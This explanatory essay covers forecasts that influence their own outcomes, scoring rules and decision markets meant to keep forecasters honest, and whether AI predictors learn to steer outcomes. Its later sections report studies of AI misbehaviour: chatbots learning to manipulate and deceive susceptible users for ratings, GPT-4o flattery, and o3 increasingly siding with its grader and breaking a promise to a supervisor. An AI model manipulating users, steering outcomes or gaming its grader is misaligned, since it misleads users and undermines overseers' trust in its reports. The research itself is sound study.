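A forecaster has an incentive to steer the outcome when it takes into account how its report will change the outcome's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider ways of choosing the report as if that probability were already settled. One way is to look for a stable report, as retraining does. When the probability is held at R(p), a strictly proper scoring rule makes R(p) the best report, so p is stable only if it is a fixed point, meaning R(p) = p.

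This restores honesty but doesn't ensure that the fixed point is a good one. As with the fundraising project in the first section, the result depends on the starting point: retraining lowers a 55% forecast of a run to 10% and raises a 65% forecast to 90%. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either fixed point, which the authors think is safer than a forecaster that picks whichever outcome is easier to predict. They suggest a client could use such a forecaster only when there is a single fixed point and it is acceptable.

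A client can apply the same idea to a long series of forecasts by measuring regret, the gap between the forecaster's score and that of an imaginary rival who knows the actual chance each forecast produced but whose own report affects nothing. A forecaster who always reports that the run is certain has an average regret of 2 × (1 − 0.946)² = 0.006 per forecast. One who always reports 10% has no regret, despite a lower score. The paper proves, under some technical conditions, that average regret approaches zero exactly when the average error does. Jagadeesan and colleagues' version of regret, in the previous section, has the opposite effect, because the rival is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced.

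A third approach is to divide the influence among many forecasters. Suppose the published forecast is an average of many traders' reports, and each trader is scored on their own report with a proper score. A trader with 1% of the weight has only 1% of the influence but is still penalized in full for a misreport. Under the quadratic score, such a trader's error is at most 0.5% of the slope of the response function. With 100 equal traders, the forecast for the bank could settle at about 91% or about 10%. Both are close to honest reports, but again nothing makes the traders choose the better one.

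The result fails if one trader has a large share of the weight or if small traders act together. If a large trader distorted the market, small traders' own reports would still be accurate, so a reader might do better to use those instead of the average. But if everyone did so, those reports would start to move the outcome. The model also leaves out traders who can act outside the market, like the chief executive who read aloud the words people had bet on.

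### Paying for accuracy alone

Boeken and colleagues propose a score that does not reward the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. It drops the uncertainty term from the expected squared error and keeps only (q − p)², the penalty for a wrong probability, which they call the divergence. For the bank, a report of 100% has a divergence of 0.003, and each of the three honest reports has a divergence of zero.

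The client doesn't know q, so it has to estimate the divergence from outcomes. A single outcome isn't enough, because a 70% forecast of an event that happens could be perfect or badly wrong. With two independent outcomes under the same forecast, the client can multiply the two errors together:

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of each error is q − p, so the average of their product is (q − p)², as required. For n outcomes, the estimate is

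(q̂ − p)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1),

where q̂ is the share of cases in which the event happened. The second term corrects for the chance variation in q̂, which would otherwise make every forecast look less accurate than it was. Boeken and colleagues give a similar estimate for outcomes measured on a scale, such as prices.

The estimate is right on average even with only two outcomes, so a forecaster who maximises the expected payment has an incentive to be honest. With few outcomes, though, the payment depends mostly on luck, and a cautious forecaster might refuse the contract. When the forecast covers several possible actions, the estimate needs at least two outcomes for each action. It therefore suits a hospital that gives the same forecast to many similar patients, but not a newspaper that forecasts a run on one bank.

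Pooling several banks wouldn't necessarily help. If one run can set off another, the outcomes aren't independent, and the average product of the errors includes their covariance, which measures how much they move together. The forecaster could then improve its payment by making the runs less connected, so it would again have an incentive to steer.

The method also requires that a correct forecast exists. No forecast is correct for the bridge where the city sends traffic officers whenever the forecast reaches 50%. The divergence is lowest for forecasts at or just below 50%, and these are still wrong by about 30 percentage points. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast always exists if the forecaster instead gives a separate probability of the outcome under each action the city might take, as long as the forecast affects the traffic only through that action.

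## Using forecasts to choose between actions

A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if someone took a stated action. No single forecast is right for the bridge with the traffic officers, but a pair of conditional forecasts can be, such as a 20% chance of a jam if the city sends officers and an 80% chance if it doesn't. These forecasts still influence whether the city sends officers, but that decision doesn't make either one wrong.

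### Forecasting an epidemic

In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, the authorities order social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%, and the wave doesn't come. If the forecast is 50% or lower, they do nothing and the wave comes. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster can correctly say that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The authorities then order distancing and see few cases, as the forecaster predicted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects global temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

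The method works only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the action. Suppose the public also reads the forecast. If the published chance of a wave without an order is above 50%, people stay at home anyway and there is no wave. If it is 50% or less, they go out and there is one. Every forecast for "no order" is then wrong, just as every forecast was before. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action, a correct forecast is not guaranteed to exist.

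The forecaster could add the public's behaviour to the conditions and give separate numbers for "no order, people stay at home" and "no order, people go out". Both numbers could be right, but the authorities can't choose what people do, so they would also need a forecast of the public's behaviour to use them.

The forecaster also has to predict what an action would cause, rather than what usually accompanies it. Authorities tend to order social distancing when cases are already rising, so past records may show more cases after an order than without one, even if the orders reduce cases.

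### Lying about the action not taken

A decision maker sees the result of only the action they take, so a forecaster faces no penalty for lying about the others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In their example, action 1 has a 50% chance of a good result and action 2 has a 25% chance. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast chance of a good result and pays the forecaster the logarithmic score for that action's forecast.

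An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.693. If the forecaster instead claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance of a good result, the decision maker takes action 2 and the expected score rises to −0.562, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The lie halves the chance of a good result. It also can't be detected from the forecaster's record, since the forecast for action 2 was correct and nobody took action 1.

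*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%. If the forecaster gives a single forecast, retraining makes it alternate between 90% and 20%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, at which the unit withholds extra care. Honest forecasts of the risk with and without extra care would save most of these patients. But under squared error, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16 if the unit provides the care and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the forecaster can score better by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%.

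This problem arises when a forecaster chooses its reports for their expected score. If the hospital instead fitted a model to records of both treated and untreated patients, the model would give the right figures. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every action always has some chance of being taken, one round of fitting gives correct conditional forecasts, and further retraining doesn't change them.

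Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster solves the problem if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Such a rule pays as much for correctly predicting a certain failure as for correctly predicting a certain success, so the forecaster would rather the decision maker take an action that is sure to fail than one that will probably succeed. Decision makers want a rule that treats outcomes alike because it lets them pay for accuracy without first putting a value on every outcome.

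The divergence payment from the previous section rewards only accuracy. It removes the motive for this lie but gives no motive for honesty. The payment is the same whether the forecaster describes action 1 truthfully or makes it sound worse than it is, because the forecast for the action taken is correct either way.

Markets have a similar weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each action and cancel the bets on actions that the decision maker doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's forecasts are 67% for solar and 40% for wind, and each trader gets points for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader knows that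 solar's real chance is 33%. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader gets nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction. The trader therefore gains by steering the company towards the action that the market has misjudged.

### Taking every action some of the time

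One remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken and to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the decision maker in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The score for an action with a 10% chance is multiplied by ten when that action is taken, so the forecaster's expected score after the division is the sum of the original expected scores for both actions. An honest forecaster expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, while one who gives action 1 a falsely low forecast expects −1.479.

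Choosing an action at random isn't enough unless the decision maker also divides the score by the probability of choosing that action. Without the division, the honest forecaster would expect a score of −0.680 and the lying forecaster −0.598, so the liar would still have the better expected score. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely marks unless those questions carry more weight.

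Chen and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, a decision maker can give forecasters a strict reason to be honest about every action only if it is prepared to take any of them. The intensive care unit would have to deny some patients care that it knows would probably save them. It could do this very rarely, but if it took an action one time in a thousand, it would have to multiply the score for that action by a thousand. Forecasters may also doubt that the decision maker will take an action that everyone agrees is terrible. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that an AI system would need a lot of training data to learn about actions that almost never happen.

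Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version of the method in which forecasters trade securities. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) used the weighted scores to train simulated forecasters.

### Paying for good results

A company can avoid choosing actions at random by paying the forecaster a share of its profits and asking which action to take. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster who receives $1 for a good result expects 50 cents from action 1 and 25 cents from action 2, so they recommend action 1.

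Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows how the decision maker can also learn the expected value of the recommended action. The decision maker offers the forecaster shares in the project at rising prices, and the forecaster buys until the next share costs more than it is worth. Suppose each share pays $1 for a good result, the first costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. If action 1 has a 50% chance of success, a forecaster who recommends it buys 50 shares and expects a profit of $12.25. If action 2 has a 25% chance, a forecaster who recommends it instead buys only 25 shares and expects a profit of $3. The decision maker can therefore infer the chance of success from the number of shares bought, and the forecaster still does best by recommending the better action.

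Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that always encourages the best recommendation can't also give the forecaster a strict reason to reveal anything else about the result. For example, a project likely to earn about $1 million can have the same expected value as one likely to earn either nothing or $2 million, and the forecaster has no incentive to say which it is recommending. Any reward for that detail could make the forecaster favour actions that are easy to predict.

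Boeken and colleagues found a way around this for decision makers who know that the best action beats the others by some minimum amount. Recommending action 2 costs the forecaster 25 cents on average, so an accuracy bonus of at most 20 cents can't make it worthwhile. The bonus still gives the forecaster a reason to predict the recommended action's results accurately. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem still holds because it also covers actions that are almost equally good, where even a tiny bonus could change the recommendation.

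The main drawback of paying for results is that the decision maker has to put a value on every outcome. This is fairly easy for a company that wants profit, but a hospital would have to weigh deaths against disability and expense. If there are several forecasters, the decision maker must also stop them from selling shares short, since a short seller profits when the project fails.

### Making forecasters compete

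Hudson's remedy uses at least two forecasters and pays each its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example, with forecasters A and B who both know the true chances.

| A's forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | B's forecasts | Action taken | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
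|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | 2 | −0.253 | +0.253 |

When forecasters A and B are both honest, their scores cancel out whichever action the decision maker takes. A more predictable action would raise both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision maker toward it. If only A makes action 1 look worse than it is, the decision maker believes B and takes action 1 anyway, and A is penalized for its error. If both make action 1 look worse than it is, the decision maker takes the worse action and each forecaster receives a payment of zero, but either could earn 0.223 by telling the truth instead. If A makes action 2 look better than it is, the decision maker takes action 2, and B gains from its honest forecast.

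The general proof is similar. Whatever action the decision maker takes, an honest forecaster can't expect less than zero, because no rival's report has a higher expected score than the truth. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, so each must expect at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, each must expect exactly zero. If a lie led to the wrong action, another forecaster could expect to earn more than zero by being honest, so no equilibrium contains such a lie. The decision maker therefore takes the best action and gets an honest forecast of its result.

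Forecasts for the rejected actions are less reliable. Suppose A gives action 2 a 10% chance instead of the correct 25%. B could gain from this error only if the decision maker took action 2, and B would have to claim a chance above 50% to make that happen. B would then lose more for exaggerating than A would for understating. But if A said 1%, B would gain by claiming 51%, so an error that large can't persist. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more actions can choose at random among those it finds acceptable. It never has to risk a disastrous action, as it would under Chen and colleagues' method.

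Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and offers this guarantee, whatever the decision maker prefers, must be zero-sum, apart from an added amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not rule out the other two remedies, because each gives up one of its conditions.

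| Remedy | Always takes the best action | Payment requires a value for each outcome | Honest forecasts for rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with weighted scores | No | No | Yes |
| Share of the results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero-sum competition | Yes | No | Within limits |

### Describing and searching many actions

Conditional forecasts can still influence the outcome if the actions are described too vaguely. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A forecaster can predict that the diner won't enjoy a particular restaurant, which leads the diner to order something cheap there and makes the prediction come true. Describing the actions in more detail fixes this, but it can make the list of actions very long.

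Hudson shows that the decision maker can search such a list by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking what would happen if it chose from each half. With 1,024 actions, ten comparisons are enough, and the forecasters remain honest even though their early answers affect later questions. The diner could choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. As a shortcut, a forecaster can first predict which action the decision maker will end up choosing, and the decision maker then compares that action with all the others as a group.

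### An experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested zero-sum competition on simulated decisions with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities using eight numbers that described the situation. The decision maker had random preferences and was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson deliberately rewarded models for steering the decision maker by adjusting each model partly according to how its forecasts changed the decision maker's choice.

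Some models trained without competition, while others competed against a frozen copy of themselves or against a slightly different forecast from the same model, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. The models trained without competition became the most accurate on the actions that the decision maker took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Both forms of competition kept improving accuracy across all the actions, and the decision maker ended up better off. An organisation that checked only the forecasts for actions it had taken would have picked the models trained without competition, which steered its decisions.

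In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train this behavior out of them. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than ending the reward for it did. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as ending the reward, as expected, since the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. The difference between the two forms of competition was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the disagreement between forecasts helped.

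The results changed little when Hudson used a different scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or added more forecasters. But a developer who knows that training rewards steering can remove that reward directly, as the second experiment did. Competition would be more useful if the developer couldn't find or remove the source of the steering. Hudson says the next step is to run tests on more realistic problems, especially with real data.

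### Unequal knowledge and collusion

Hudson's proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters agree that wind has a 40% chance of profit, but one wrongly gives solar 67% while the other correctly gives it 33%. A company that believes the more favourable forecast chooses solar, the worse investment. Both forecasters are honest, and the better-informed one earns 2/9 of a point on average from its rival's mistake.

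Averaging the two forecasts can bring back the incentive to lie. If the mistaken forecaster reports 45% for solar, honest reports average 39% and the company correctly chooses wind. The better-informed forecaster can raise its report from 33% to 36%, which lifts the average above 40%. The company switches to solar, and the forecaster gains because its rival's error is larger. Hudson is less concerned about unequal knowledge when both forecasts come from the same model, and the experiments support this when the forecasts differ slightly.

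Averaging is also riskier with three or more forecasters. If they all understate how well the best action would turn out, one forecaster who switches to an honest forecast may not raise the average enough to change the decision. An earlier version of Hudson (2024) shows that the result still holds if forecasters can form groups, because all but one could correct the average together and profit at the expense of the one left out.

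Collusion doesn't change the forecasters' total payment, which is always zero. Two forecasters who both make action 1 look worse than it is are paid the same as two honest ones. Either could earn more by breaking the agreement, but a small outside reward might be enough to prevent that. Two copies of one AI model may not need an agreement. If each expects the other to give the same report, each expects a payment of zero whatever it reports, so the payments give it no reason to be honest.

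All three remedies also assume that forecasters care only about what the decision maker pays them. A maker of wind turbines would want the company to choose wind whatever the scoring rule. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that keep experts honest even when they have a stake in the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, these payments compensate the expert when the decision maker takes an action the expert likes less. The decision maker would need some idea of how much the expert stands to lose. The method also assumes that the action doesn't affect the forecast event, so it doesn't cover the company's choice between solar and wind.

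## Whether an AI predictor would learn to steer outcomes

The last two sections assumed a forecaster that looks for the report with the highest expected score. An analyst paid by score has an obvious reason to do that. An AI predictor does it only if training has produced a system that compares possible reports by their consequences. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would produce such a system.

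### An AI that only answers questions

The dispute grew out of a proposal to build AI systems that only answer questions, because a very capable system with badly chosen goals could do great damage by acting on them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called such a system an oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They examined ways of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

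Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought much of the feared danger came from assuming that an AI would carry out the actions it evaluated. In a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), he argued that a computer able to calculate the results of possible actions could simply report them. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, developed this into a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with the reasons. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver.

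A reader who commented on Karnofsky's essay pointed out that the calculation is ambiguous. The program could predict what would happen if people took an action, or what would happen if it displayed a recommendation to take that action. For a navigation service, the first prediction is the travel time on a route, while the second also includes the traffic that the recommendation creates. A program that uses the second prediction to decide what to display is choosing an action, even if it can only display text.

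Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) applied this worry to a machine trained only to predict. An intern at the company that builds the machine notices that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine must somehow pick one. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what was observed, which may never lead to a self-fulfilling answer. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing the events they bet on. The story doesn't settle who is right.

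Whether an AI predictor would learn to steer outcomes depends on two claims. The first is that some report would score better because of its effect on the outcome. This is often true, and it can be calculated once the scoring rule and the response function are known. The second is that training would produce a system that finds such reports. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same distinction. It calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it wouldn't.

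### What different kinds of training reward

The best argument against the second claim is that most training uses a fixed set of records. The model's predictions can't change those records during training, so no prediction gets a better score by influencing events.

For example, suppose the lender from the first section, whose response function is R(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p, has been forecasting 10%, and 10% of its borrowers have defaulted. The table compares three forecasts on those records and on new borrowers, who will respond to the forecast.

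| Forecast | Squared error on stored records | Squared error on new borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0904 | 0.0803 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 12% | 0.0904 | 0.0995 |

On stored records, 10% is the best forecast, and being too low is as bad as being too high. Training on those records doesn't reward a model for forecasting 8%, even though 8% is better than 10% on new borrowers because it leads to fewer defaults.

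Training on new outcomes doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose the lender updates its model by gradient descent after every loan. Like ordinary retraining, each update treats the outcome as unaffected by the forecast, so the forecast settles at 10%. But if the lender tries slightly different forecasts on new borrowers and keeps whichever scores best, the forecast will move to 8%, then lower, and eventually to zero. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earned a high reward, works the second way when the reward comes from live outcomes.

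Much of the argument that followed Demski's story was about this difference. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Lukas Finnveden objected that if a predictor made forecasts about the real world and was scored on what happened next, training would favour one that found such prophecies. Maxwell answered that this sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design under discussion. Finnveden added that developers might not notice the difference, because they could believe they were training a model on ordinary data while its forecasts were changing those data.

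Even a predictor that learns by live trial and error may not discover steering if outcomes respond only weakly to its forecasts. The lender would need about 2,500 loans at each forecast to tell reliably that 8% scores better than 12%. If the slope of the response function were 0.08, the rough figure from the Mexican credit card experiment, the lender would need about 140,000 loans at each.

### Self-fulfilling answers from a predictor that doesn't model itself

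Maxwell argues that a predictor has no special information about itself. Its model of the world may include a machine that makes predictions, but represents that machine like any other object. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company is overvalued, realises that the column would make investors sell, and looks for something to write that would still be true after publication. This is a search for a fixed point, and Maxwell thinks a predictor would need extra machinery to carry it out.

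In a comment on Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that ends up with a self-fulfilling answer without any such check. In each round, either A or B happens. If the predictor announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for the effect of its announcements. It estimates from past rounds how often B happens and announces B with that frequency.

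Suppose it starts by announcing B half the time. B then happens in 50.5% of rounds, because a few of the announcements of A fail. The predictor raises its estimate slightly, so it announces B slightly more often, and B becomes more common still. In general, if it announces B with frequency f, B happens with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is above f until f reaches 1. Kosoy concludes that the predictor will end up announcing B every time.

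The result is correct, but the drift can be extremely slow. If the predictor gives every past round equal weight, halving the share of A takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it has already seen. If A failed half the time after being announced, four times as many rounds would be enough. The drift favours the more reliable prophecy here, but it isn't a search for a low loss, since the same kind of learning leaves the lender at 10% when a forecast of zero would have a lower loss. Kosoy's example therefore supports the intern's worry that a predictor might settle on a self-fulfilling answer nobody chose, but it doesn't show that the predictor would look for outcomes that are easy to predict.

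Demski gave a more lifelike case in the same discussion. A person often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. This makes their behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular again, although neither the person nor the machine is trying to produce this result.

A predictor can also arrive at a fixed point by modelling another forecaster. In the bank example from the section on scoring, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. If an AI system knows that a trusted newspaper is about to publish a forecast, and that the newspaper is nearly always right, it will find that only those three forecasts are consistent with what it knows. It has to pick one of them, even though its own forecast may not affect the outcome.

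A predictor's beliefs about itself can matter in the same way. A commenter called Bunthut imagined a predictor that believes, for whatever reason, that "the metal box on your desk", which is the predictor itself, always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks whether some digital records will survive for a century. The box's answer affects how carefully the owner protects the records, and so whether they survive. The predictor works out which self-fulfilling answer would lead the owner to buy the most paper, and hence the most paperclips, and gives that answer. The answer is accurate, and the predictor's belief about the box is also true because the predictor acted on it.

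The sharpest disagreement was over whether a predictor would come to recognise itself. Evan Hubinger argued that a model whose data contained enough information about itself would have to represent how it makes predictions. It would then hold that information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its picture of the world. Because training tends to favour simpler models, Hubinger expected the model to use the same machinery for both. Maxwell replied that a file-compression program is no better at compressing its own source code than that of any other program.

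Neither side had experimental evidence. Even if Hubinger is right, a model could predict its own answers well without choosing between them based on their effects.

### Four routes to a predictor that steers

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might take that step although nobody designed it to.

One possibility is that the model learns to search. Training on a wide range of hard problems might produce a model that generates several candidate answers and picks the one with the highest estimated score. If that estimate accounts for how people will react to the answer, the model is doing what Maxwell's stock analyst does, except that it selects for the highest score rather than for a prediction that stays true.

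Another route is selection by something other than gradient descent. A developer may train many models and keep those with the best results, or clients may renew their contracts with whichever forecasting company has the best record. Either way, a forecaster that happens to make outcomes more predictable has an advantage, even if nobody knows why its results are better. This route has the most direct experimental support.

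The third route is generalisation. Suppose a developer trains a model only on past events and then uses it to publish forecasts. Two rules would fit the training data equally well: "report what will probably happen" and "report whatever will score best". They give different answers only once reports can change outcomes. Because past outcomes are fixed, training on them does not reward steering, but the developer also cannot use them to tell which rule the model learned.

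In Hudson's last route, developers might build powerful models without relying on gradients. The argument that gradient descent treats outcomes as given would then no longer apply.

Hudson doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. Hudson's experiment with eight actions doesn't help estimate this, because it was designed to reward steering.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Hudson and three colleagues, considers the problem for language models. It proposes using one to predict what text would appear in a given situation. For example, a researcher could ask for the text of a future paper that solves some problem. The model should be "consequence-blind", meaning that its output doesn't depend on what that output will cause. The paper treats self-fulfilling prophecies separately, because a model that ignores consequences may still have to predict a world that contains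 its own predictions. It also leaves open whether a language model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning or starts pursuing reward. Hudson cites the paper for the most extreme version of the worry about steering, which is that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

### When an outer loop chooses the learners

Krueger and colleagues tested the selection route with a simple problem. A learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

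Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1, so honest predictions have an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes all error on the first. This lowers the total to about 1.25, so there is an incentive to steer from the start.

Ordinary gradient descent didn't find this strategy. The update to the second prediction uses only the error on the second number, which always pulls the prediction back towards zero. The benefit of a nonzero prediction comes one step later, on a different number.

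Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learners' settings that runs many learners side by side. After a fixed interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the copies' settings. A learner whose second prediction has drifted above 0.5 will have a low error at the end of the interval, so it gets copied. With this addition, learners often settled on the steering prediction, although the measure of success hadn't changed.

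Their second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. The learners were meant to maximize only the current reward, which should have made them defect every time. But some of those with an outer loop learned to cooperate, as did some without one that used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

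A third experiment simulated a news service that recommends articles. Users' interests shifted in response to what they saw, and dissatisfied users left. Recommenders chosen by an outer loop changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. They also changed the mix of users more than other recommenders that predicted clicks equally well. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these reactions into the simulation, so the experiment measures how much a training method exploits such reactions when they exist.

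One remedy that has been tested is context swapping, which keeps moving each learner between copies of the environment so that a learner that changes one copy moves on before it can benefit. This worked in two simple tests but failed in a news simulation, so a developer would have to check any such remedy on their own system.

Population-based training reveals the incentive unusually well because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, many times in one run. A company that compares two finished models once a year selects far more weakly. But companies do compare models by their live results, and A/B tests on millions of users can detect small differences.

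### Recommenders and chatbots trained on people's reactions

A recommender system displays what it predicts a user will click on. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) trained one with Q-learning on simulated readers of political news. The system consistently learned to show them polarising articles early, which made their later clicks easier to get. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) also found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted the preferences of simulated users. Penalising large shifts reduced this effect while keeping much of the engagement.

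Both studies depend on an assumption about how people's tastes respond to what they are shown, and real users may be harder to influence. In a large experiment around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. After three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation had not measurably changed. Three months is a short time, and the participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years, but the result still counts against the large, quick shifts that the simulations assume. The experiment didn't test whether the algorithms had learned to cause any shift.

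Language models can be trained on users' reactions too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to get good ratings from users played by other language models. The chatbots learned to do this through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a chatbot could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users.

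A milder case comes from a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other training signals. This is evidence that training on people's reactions can produce behaviour aimed at getting good reactions. But flattery wins a good rating in the current conversation, so the case is not evidence that the model had learned to change users to make them easier to please later.

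### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

AI systems trained specifically to forecast are the closest thing to Predict-O-Matic. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. It was as accurate as much larger models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) used questions generated from news reports and had their model search a stored collection of articles so that it couldn't look up the answers.

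Both used reinforcement learning on questions that had already been resolved. The model could try many different forecasts, but none of them could affect an election or a price from the previous year. Using reinforcement learning therefore didn't put either one on the dangerous side of the distinction between Maxwell's and Finnveden's designs. The risk of steering depends on whether outcomes can respond to the forecasts during training.

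Developers have a practical reason to keep working this way. A question that resolves in a year gives no reward until then, whereas a stored set of questions can be used thousands of times in a day. Live training is practical, however, for questions that resolve within hours or days, such as those about prices, and in financial markets a widely followed forecast can move the price it is about.

A model trained on resolved questions could still generalise to steering outcomes when its forecasts can influence them. It may have learned to report what is likely, or to do whatever earns the reward, and its record on past questions can't show which.

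### Models that side with their grader

An experiment on programming tasks comes close to testing that difference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models do what their users and developers want or what they believe will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

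The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to make them falsely believe that the grader and users want different things. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers measured how much the model followed the grader by subtracting the second copy's rate of using list comprehensions from the first's. For example, rates of 90% and 20% would give a difference of 70 percentage points.

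Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' style because it reasoned graders would reward siding with users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. An earlier method that described only one party's preference had failed because models treated that preference as shared by the other parties.

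They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on, though the increase was stronger on some tasks than on others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

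In a further test with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded task completion. So the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep the promise.

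Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The version that learned to cheat followed the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.
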